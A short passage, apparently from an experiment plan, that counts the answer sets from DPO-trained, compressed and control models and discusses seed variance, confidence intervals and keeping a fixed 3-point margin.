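Excluding the pilot, there are nine sets of answers: two from the starting checkpoint, one from the compressed copy, five from the DPO models and one from the control. Each set covers 5,000 questions in one mode, for a total of 45,000 answers.

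Five seeds may still be too few for an unstable task. If the results vary between seeds as much as Yuan's extraction scores did, the interval will extend 2.2 points below the average, and a task with an average loss of just 1 point will fail a 3-point margin. The team can then train more models, or report the smallest loss that the data rule out. It should not widen the margin after seeing the result.
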